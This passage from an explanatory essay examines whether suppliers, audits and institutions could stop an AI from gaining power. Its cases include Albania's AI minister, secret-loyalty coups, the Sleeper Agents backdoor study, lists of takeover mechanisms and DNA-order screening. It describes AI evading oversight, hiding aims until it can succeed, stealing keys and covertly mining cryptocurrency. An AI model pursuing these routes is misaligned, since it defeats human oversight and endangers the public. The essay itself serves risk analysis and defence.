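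Prosecutors accuse senior officials of steering contracts to a criminal group for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. They also suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. More than €40 million in assets is subject to seizure. In mid-August 2026 the two officials and two company owners faced charges, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone.

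The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and nobody has shown that the software was corrupt. The case matters because of who would run an automated system. A company that can no longer bribe the official who scores the bids can try to bribe whoever writes the scoring rules or enters the data. Three months before the investigation became public, a commentary published by European Western Balkans (2025) warned that patronage networks could work more efficiently behind a façade of innovation, and noted that Albania had no independent watchdog to examine how the AI worked.

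### How an appointed system gets what it needs

An AI system inside a ministry acts through the ministry's accounts and legal powers. It has a borrowed customer, but one whose owner has lent the account openly and had every right to do so. Suppose that Albania did what Rama announced and let Diella run a tender for school computers:

| Step | What the AI would do | What an outsider would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
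| Announce the tender | Write the requirements | Bidders see an official notice |
| Choose the winner | Score the bids | Bidders see the ministry's decision |
| Sign the contract | Prepare it for an official | The winner sees an authorised signature |
| Pay | Prepare the payment order | The bank sees the treasury's account |
| Keep running | Send requests to a model | Microsoft sees a government customer |

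None of these outsiders has a reason to refuse. The bank has to check that whoever orders the payment is authorized to do so, and the official is. The winning company wants the sale. Microsoft could withdraw the model, but it would lose a paying government customer, and AKSHI could probably switch to an open-weight model on its own servers.

*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government. She said she had never consented to their use for the virtual minister, and the government denies misusing her likeness. Even if she wins, Rama could give Diella another face.

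The same would be true in a company or an army. An AI system in a finance department could pay invoices from the company's account, and one in an army's supply branch could order fuel and ammunition from firms that already sell to the army. An AI system that exercised state powers, such as taxing or arresting people, would also have authority that an agent could not buy with any amount of stolen cryptocurrency.

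### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Even if sellers won't refuse, people inside the institution might. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this obstacle. They are mainly concerned with a leader or small group using AI to seize power, not with an AI acting for itself.

The argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed many other people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. If enough of them refuse, the ruler fails. In August 1991, for example, the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

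Once AI systems and robots can do the work of soldiers, analysts and clerks, a leader could replace anyone who might refuse an illegal order. If the replacements obey whoever is in charge, nobody will be left to refuse it.

The loyalty could also be secret. A senior person at an AI company could train a model to serve his or her interests while behaving normally in every test. If that model helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Governments and armies would install these systems themselves, believing them neutral. A small group with sole access to the most capable models could also use them to plan, hack and design weapons while its opponents had nothing comparable.

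Some experimental evidence suggests that a model could hide a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is simple, and it would probably be much harder to build, without anyone noticing, a model that stayed loyal to one person for years and judged for itself when to act.

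AI could replace people sooner in some institutions than in others. Albania's government was eager to automate procurement, but after more than a year it has only got as far as planning risk analysis. AI companies are moving much faster. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anyone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would have to do it at a company like this, where fewer humans now write the code.

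An AI system with aims of its own could take the same route. If it hid those aims well enough to be appointed, it would have the powers of the post, and the bank would still see the treasury's account.

### Courts, audits and divided command

Institutions have long experience of disloyal members and have built defences against them. In Albania, prosecutors charged the heads of an agency under the prime minister's authority. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and within three hours parliament voted to end it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

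But people carried out each of these checks. An army commander in Seoul later testified that he had disobeyed an order to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. If obedient machines had been at the doors, the vote might not have happened. Courts have the same weakness, since a judgment against a ruler has little effect if the ruler controls everyone who would enforce it.

Audits are good at catching repeated favouritism, such as a system that keeps choosing one company's expensive bids, because auditors can compare its choices with the rules. If a system were made to serve someone's interests on a single occasion, the records would show nothing until then, so auditors would have to examine the model itself. A month after Diella's appointment, the government had published no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. It has since said that Diella's decisions will be auditable,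 but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews.

Losing bidders may be a better check than auditors. They know their own trade, have money at stake and don't work for the ministry, so automating the ministry does not remove them. If the kidnapping allegation is true, someone was willing to commit a violent crime to stop one entrepreneur's appeals.

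Divided command means that no one can give a dangerous order alone, but it works only if the second person is able to disagree with the first. Two officers advised by the same model might approve the same bad order, and a hidden loyalty in that model would then defeat both checks. Rama's 83 assistants raise a milder version of this problem, because the members of parliament they help are supposed to question the government, yet the assistants would be connected to the government's own system. Using models from several developers would help, unless the developers had all built on the same underlying model.

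For now the reply is stronger than the argument, because humans still hold nearly all the posts that matter, but it weakens each time a government gives one to a machine. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before governments do that, including AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and access to powerful models for more than a few people.

### The dispute of November 2026

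A government might also openly give AI authority because it believed AI would use that authority better. AI company leaders publicly argued about this in November 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

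Executives at rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball called acceptance of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it is good.

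Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had favoured letting AI take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he thought society would need time to adapt. He had also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. This kind of replacement worries Davidson and colleagues because the weapons would do soldiers' work without being able to refuse orders. But Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions.

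*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to give AI more freedom in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, and that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him.

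The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. None of these executives argued for government by AI, and all of their companies sell AI to a worried public, so each has a reason to present itself as the defender of human control. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks mostly concern particular uses of AI, so they are compatible with his denial, but how much control those uses would give AI depends on where one draws the line between performing a task and governing.

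In public procurement, it is hard to separate administrative tasks from the use of state power. Software might score bids for school computers better than a tired or bribed official, but scoring them is also a use of state power over public money. A government could hand many such tasks to AI one at a time without anyone voting on whether AI should govern.

Amodei's other condition, that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", does not settle Diella's case either. A prime minister with a parliamentary majority appointed it, and his opponents still called it unconstitutional. Rama proposed a more demanding rule at the United Nations in September 2026. Every decision that affects the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That rule would keep someone responsible,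 but an official who approves two hundred AI recommendations in a day could be answering for decisions that the AI had in effect made.

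## How much of a feared AI takeover would need a supplier

Control of a government's purchasing is one of many kinds of power that people fear AI might gain. Two influential lists cover most of the others. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, names six skills that would help an AI take over the world if it were far better at them than everyone around it. Bostrom calls these "cognitive superpowers". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes eleven mechanisms for gaining power, some based on Bostrom's. Carlsmith wanted partly to show how hard it would be for even a very capable AI to get from seeking power to keeping it.

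*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, summarises what an AI could use each superpower for. Hacking, for example, would let it steal hardware and money or escape from human control.

The table sorts all seventeen items by the most practical way for an agent to get a useful amount of each, judging by the cases since 2010. The agent is assumed to start without a bank account, a front company or human allies. A question mark means the label is doubtful.

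| List | Item | Type | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | Intelligence amplification | Borrowed customer? | Training needs many processors, which the AI's developer already has |
| Bostrom | Strategising | No purchase | Planning needs only the processors the agent already runs on |
| Bostrom | Social manipulation | No purchase | Free accounts can reach people |
| Bostrom | Hacking | No purchase | Breaking in needs no seller's consent |
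| Bostrom | Technology research | Own-name purchase? | Testing a design takes laboratories and materials |
| Bostrom | Economic productivity | Own-name purchase? | Earning money openly takes an account to receive it |
| Carlsmith | Capability enhancement | Borrowed customer? | Same as intelligence amplification |
| Carlsmith | Secrecy | No purchase? | An agent can hide by avoiding monitored places and posing as a human |
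| Carlsmith | Hacking | No purchase | Same as in Bostrom's list |
| Carlsmith | Computing power | Borrowed customer? | Stolen keys have supplied far more than hacked machines |
| Carlsmith | Financial resources | No purchase? | Stealing cryptocurrency needs no seller |
| Carlsmith | Automated infrastructure | Borrowed customer? | A captured factory still buys on its owner's account |
| Carlsmith | Human labour | No purchase? | Persuasion, promises and threats can replace wages |
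| Carlsmith | Social influence | No purchase | Same as social manipulation |
| Carlsmith | Technology development | Own-name purchase? | Same as technology research |
| Carlsmith | Coordination | No purchase | Copies can exchange messages for free |
| Carlsmith | Destructive capacity | Own-name purchase? | Somebody has to make most of the weapons |

Nine items need no purchase, four need a borrowed customer and four an own-name purchase.

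The labels for computing power, intelligence amplification and capability enhancement depend on where the AI is. An AI inside an AI company can use the company's processors, as OpenAI's agents did. An agent outside a company could steal enough computing power to keep running, but training a better model is much harder. Carlsmith notes that if building a system took enormous resources, improving it could take even more. Such an agent would probably have to rent processors in bulk, which would make all three items own-name purchases.

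The lists label money differently because they describe different ways of getting it. Bostrom's "economic productivity" means earning it, while Carlsmith also includes stealing it and gaining influence over rich people. But stolen money is useful only if someone accepts it, which is why North Korea needs launderers.

Secrecy and human labour may each need a supplier. One of Carlsmith's examples of secrecy is a shell company, which would need a bank to do business, and many people will work only for pay. An agent could take over an automated factory by hacking it, without buying anything, but the factory would stop when its materials ran out unless the agent kept ordering more in the owner's name.

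Destructive capacity was the hardest to sort. Carlsmith's examples range from nuclear and biological weapons to attacks on supplies of food, water and energy. Somebody has to make the weapons, but a hacker can attack a power grid that already exists.

### Why the count does not measure danger

A reasonable person could move all four own-name items to other columns. An AI might do its research inside a laboratory that employs it, earn wages under someone else's name as North Korea's remote workers do, and cause damage by hacking. Neither list would then include an own-name purchase that gatekeepers could refuse. The count also depends on how finely an author divides the subject. Carlsmith puts five kinds of destruction under one heading, and listing them separately could double the own-name items from four to eight without any increase in the danger.

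Even if everyone agreed on how many items need a supplier, the count would leave out how the items combine. Suppose a plan needs hacking, secrecy and a weapon, and only the weapon has to come from a supplier. The supplier can stop the whole plan by refusing to sell, even though the other two items involve no purchase.

A supplier's refusal achieves much less when the AI can use something else instead. *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI not good at improving itself could manipulate human researchers into helping. It could also win them over with money it had earned or obtained by hacking.

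### The case that physical power has to be bought

Even if every no-purchase label in the table is right, there is still a good argument for trusting suppliers to contain AI. Hacking and persuasion give an agent information, access and helpers, but it runs on chips that eventually fail, in buildings that need electricity and cooling. If it got rid of the people who provide these things, it would soon stop running unless it had its own mines, power stations and factories, and robots to work in them. Greater capability would not give it these facilities, because even a brilliant chip design is useless without a factory to make the chip.

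An AI would find it hard to equip an advanced chip factory in secret. Carlsmith notes that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs well over $100 million. Nobody could get one with a stolen card or a false name, because ASML has only a handful of customers for them, its engineers help to install and maintain them, and the Dutch government controls where they may be exported.

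Large projects are also hard to hide. Carlsmith makes this point about science and manufacturing, which can require conspicuous buildings and equipment as well as workers and slow physical experiments. A model in Palisade's tests could copy itself in less than an hour, but a factory takes years to build, which gives hundreds of suppliers, inspectors and neighbours time to ask who owns it.

Seizing a finished factory would help an AI only briefly, because the factory would need regular deliveries of materials and spare parts, and its suppliers could refuse any order.

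A seller's refusal can also matter when the product is small and cheap. Some companies make DNA to order for researchers, who use it to develop vaccines and other medicines. Synthetic DNA could also help an agent or a terrorist cause a pandemic. These companies are probably the best example of sellers who could prevent a catastrophe by turning a customer away.

### How well DNA suppliers screen their customers

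A DNA supplier can check both the buyer and the order. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. When an order contains a sequence linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, they should also check that the customer and the intended use are legitimate.

Few products reveal as much about a buyer's intentions as synthetic DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points of intervention against biological attacks and found none as promising. Orders for ordinary laboratory equipment, steel, electricity or rented processors reveal almost nothing about their purpose, so success in screening DNA would not show that other suppliers could recognise a dangerous customer.

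Much of the gene synthesis industry screens orders voluntarily. Companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop common safeguards, and its members include large Chinese firms. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites expert estimates that 20 per cent of orders still go unscreened.

Suppliers that screen have higher costs than those that don't, mainly because checking customers is expensive. But a study cited by IFP found that AI could reduce the cost of checking from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer.

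American law already obliges suppliers to keep certain regulated sequences from unauthorised buyers, as *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains, but there was no enforceable duty to follow the government's broader screening guidance. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, sets out its terms:

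- People and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

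The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover companies, laboratories or individuals who spend private money, and an agent's front company would almost certainly be in that group. Suppliers that also serve federally funded customers may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market, and bills in both chambers would be a step toward that.

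*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage of new US rules on synthetic DNA, quotes three American scientists who broadly support screening. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the responsible agency would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States.

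By IFP's count, about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China and a quarter are in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that China has no national screening policy and that Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Union is considering a mandatory system with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins argue that an American law covering all buyers could affect about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

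In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, also asks legislators to cover DNA-making equipment. Industries rarely ask for regulation, but a law would stop careless competitors from undercutting the companies that already screen.

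In the best-known test of voluntary screening, Esvelt's laboratory at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The customer was an organisation that did no laboratory work, and the delivery address was an office. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material, and only one recognised a hazard and asked for proof of safety approval. UNMC, the University of Nebraska Medical Center, quotes the researchers' conclusion that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 had failed to reject "lightly disguised orders".

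Belonging to the consortium made almost no difference, as 12 of the 13 members tested shipped the orders and so did 24 of the 25 other companies. Esvelt stressed in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the orders succeeded even with companies that check for hazardous sequences.

IFP says people in the field hotly debated the test's methods, but several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and governments, also found current screening inadequate. Suppliers may have improved since 2023. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, suppliers have been able to take independent blinded tests of whether they recognise dangerous sequences since October 2025. Checks on customers are harder to test because they involve conversations and judgement.

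IFP's model suggests that screening gives almost no protection when few companies do it, because buyers can go elsewhere, but that protection improves rapidly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of companies screen. IFP's target is for over 80 per cent of companies to screen. Screening 80 per cent of orders is not enough to meet that target, because a few large companies could receive most of the orders while many small ones check nothing.

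IFP also argues that screening can work without catching every buyer. After some American cities introduced LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars, thefts fell sharply even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. Thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. An order that led to an investigation could expose an AI agent and anyone helping it, even though the agent cannot be sent to prison. IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen. That position is hard to reconcile with the new American policy, under which buyers must know which suppliers have a certificate.

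On this evidence, DNA suppliers could be very useful for blocking dangerous orders, but they don't yet do it reliably. An agent's chances of buying something dangerous today would depend heavily on which company it asked.

### Physical effects through other people's equipment

An agent can sometimes affect the physical world without buying equipment, by taking control of equipment that other people own. On 23 December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They largely used the companies' own software to open circuit breakers, so no seller of electrical equipment could have stopped them by refusing a sale.

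The power came back within hours, after engineers went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Without a supplier, a hacker can cause a blackout much more easily than keep a country under control, and people can often undo the damage if they still know how to run things manually.

An AI could also get around suppliers through willing people. Someone with a job at an approved laboratory would pass a check on the customer, though a check on the order might still stop the sale. Suppliers have less control over equipment already in laboratories. The new American policy requires new DNA-making machines to block unauthorised jobs, but Gronvall worries about the many older machines, which manufacturers do not have to replace or buy back.

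The most serious answer to the physical-goods argument is that an AI might never need to build its own economy, because people could put it in charge of the existing one. Carlsmith thinks an AI could rely mainly on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. Suppose a carmaker let an AI run its factories and order its steel. The steel company would see a customer with a long history of paying its bills. Even if the AI began using some of the steel for its own purposes, the steel company would have no reason to refuse its orders until somebody at the carmaker noticed.

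This answer works better for the future than for the present. Most factories still need people to repair machines, drive lorries and unload deliveries. These people can refuse to cooperate, and some would notice strange activity before any supplier did. Carlsmith notes that infrastructure that needed no human labour would be much easier for an AI to control. The physical-goods argument is right that an agent cannot yet do without people, but it overestimates how much of their help the agent would have to buy.

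### Defences that do not depend on a sale

When a route to power involves no purchases, whoever runs the computer, factory or power grid has to defend it. Patching a software flaw works against every intruder who relies on it, even if no one knows who they are. For example, when Google made Gemini reject unrestricted API keys, thieves could no longer use any stolen key of that kind with Gemini.

AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Google's use of language models in fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. They think such automated search tends to favour defenders. That is plausible for a company like Google, which can fix its own software, but less so for a small business that rarely installs updates. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was, then look for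 machines that haven't installed it. Patching one flaw also leaves others open, as OpenAI's July tests showed.

An owner who revokes a stolen credential can shut out an intruder without identifying it, as Hugging Face did. Owners can also limit the damage in advance by giving each program only the access it needs for its task, a principle called least privilege. A key that opened one folder and expired after an hour would be of little use to a thief who found it a month later. But programs stop working when their access is too narrow or expires too soon, which tempts busy programmers to issue broad, permanent keys.

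People who run computers can also watch for behaviour that banks never see, such as the network traffic that revealed ROME's cryptocurrency mining. In Carlsmith's example of an AI that is easy to correct, the AI tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and even then the laboratory running it, rather than a bank, notices and shuts it down. He contrasts this with an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers. Each owner might notice something odd about one machine, but somebody would have to combine their reports to realise how far the AI had spread.

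Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly for resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It involves preparing in advance so that accidents and attacks do less damage. They favour this partly because an AI model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email, for example, might be for an advertising campaign or a fraud. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, using measures such as email filters, safer web browsers and staff training.

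They divide resilience policies into four groups:

- strengthening democracy, the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the expertise and trust that other defences need, for example through research funding and more technical staff in government;
- measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI more widely, including through open-weight models, so that defenders have it and no single company or regulator controls it.

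Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that enforcing nonproliferation would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as AI gets cheaper to build. The policy could also leave many products dependent on the same model, so one flaw would expose them all. But they admit that spreading AI could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend going ahead cautiously while being ready to change course.

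An open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in it suffered, but such models would also help an agent trying to copy itself.

Some critics accept many of these policies but not the reasoning behind them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens agrees that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right on whether AI will make the labour market unrecognisable by 2035, but she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. She argues that gradual early effects do not prove AI will remain like earlier technologies, and that its unusual power makes strong defences even more important. This disagreement matters most for the policy of spreading AI more widely, since early warning systems and better security make sense on either view.

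Carlsmith, writing before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, gave reasons to doubt that society would learn from its mistakes in time. Early incidents might lead to better laws and safer products. But a more capable AI would also be better at predicting what people would catch, so it could behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding. Developers who punished a model for lying might only teach it to avoid lies they could detect. Competition could also push companies to use systems they knew to be unsafe. Carlsmith still thought human efforts to correct these problems might well be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

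Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception, and if that fails, there are further defences outside the model. This is a reasonable answer if failures come one at a time and are small enough to survive. It is much weaker if a system hides its aims until it can do enormous damage, because the first clear evidence might come too late.

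Biological attacks are a hard case for resilience because people can die before a vaccine reaches them, whereas electricity companies can restore power after an attack. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against natural pandemics. But IFP says low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the rollout was the fastest in history. It sees screening as a way to gain time while governments build these slower defences.
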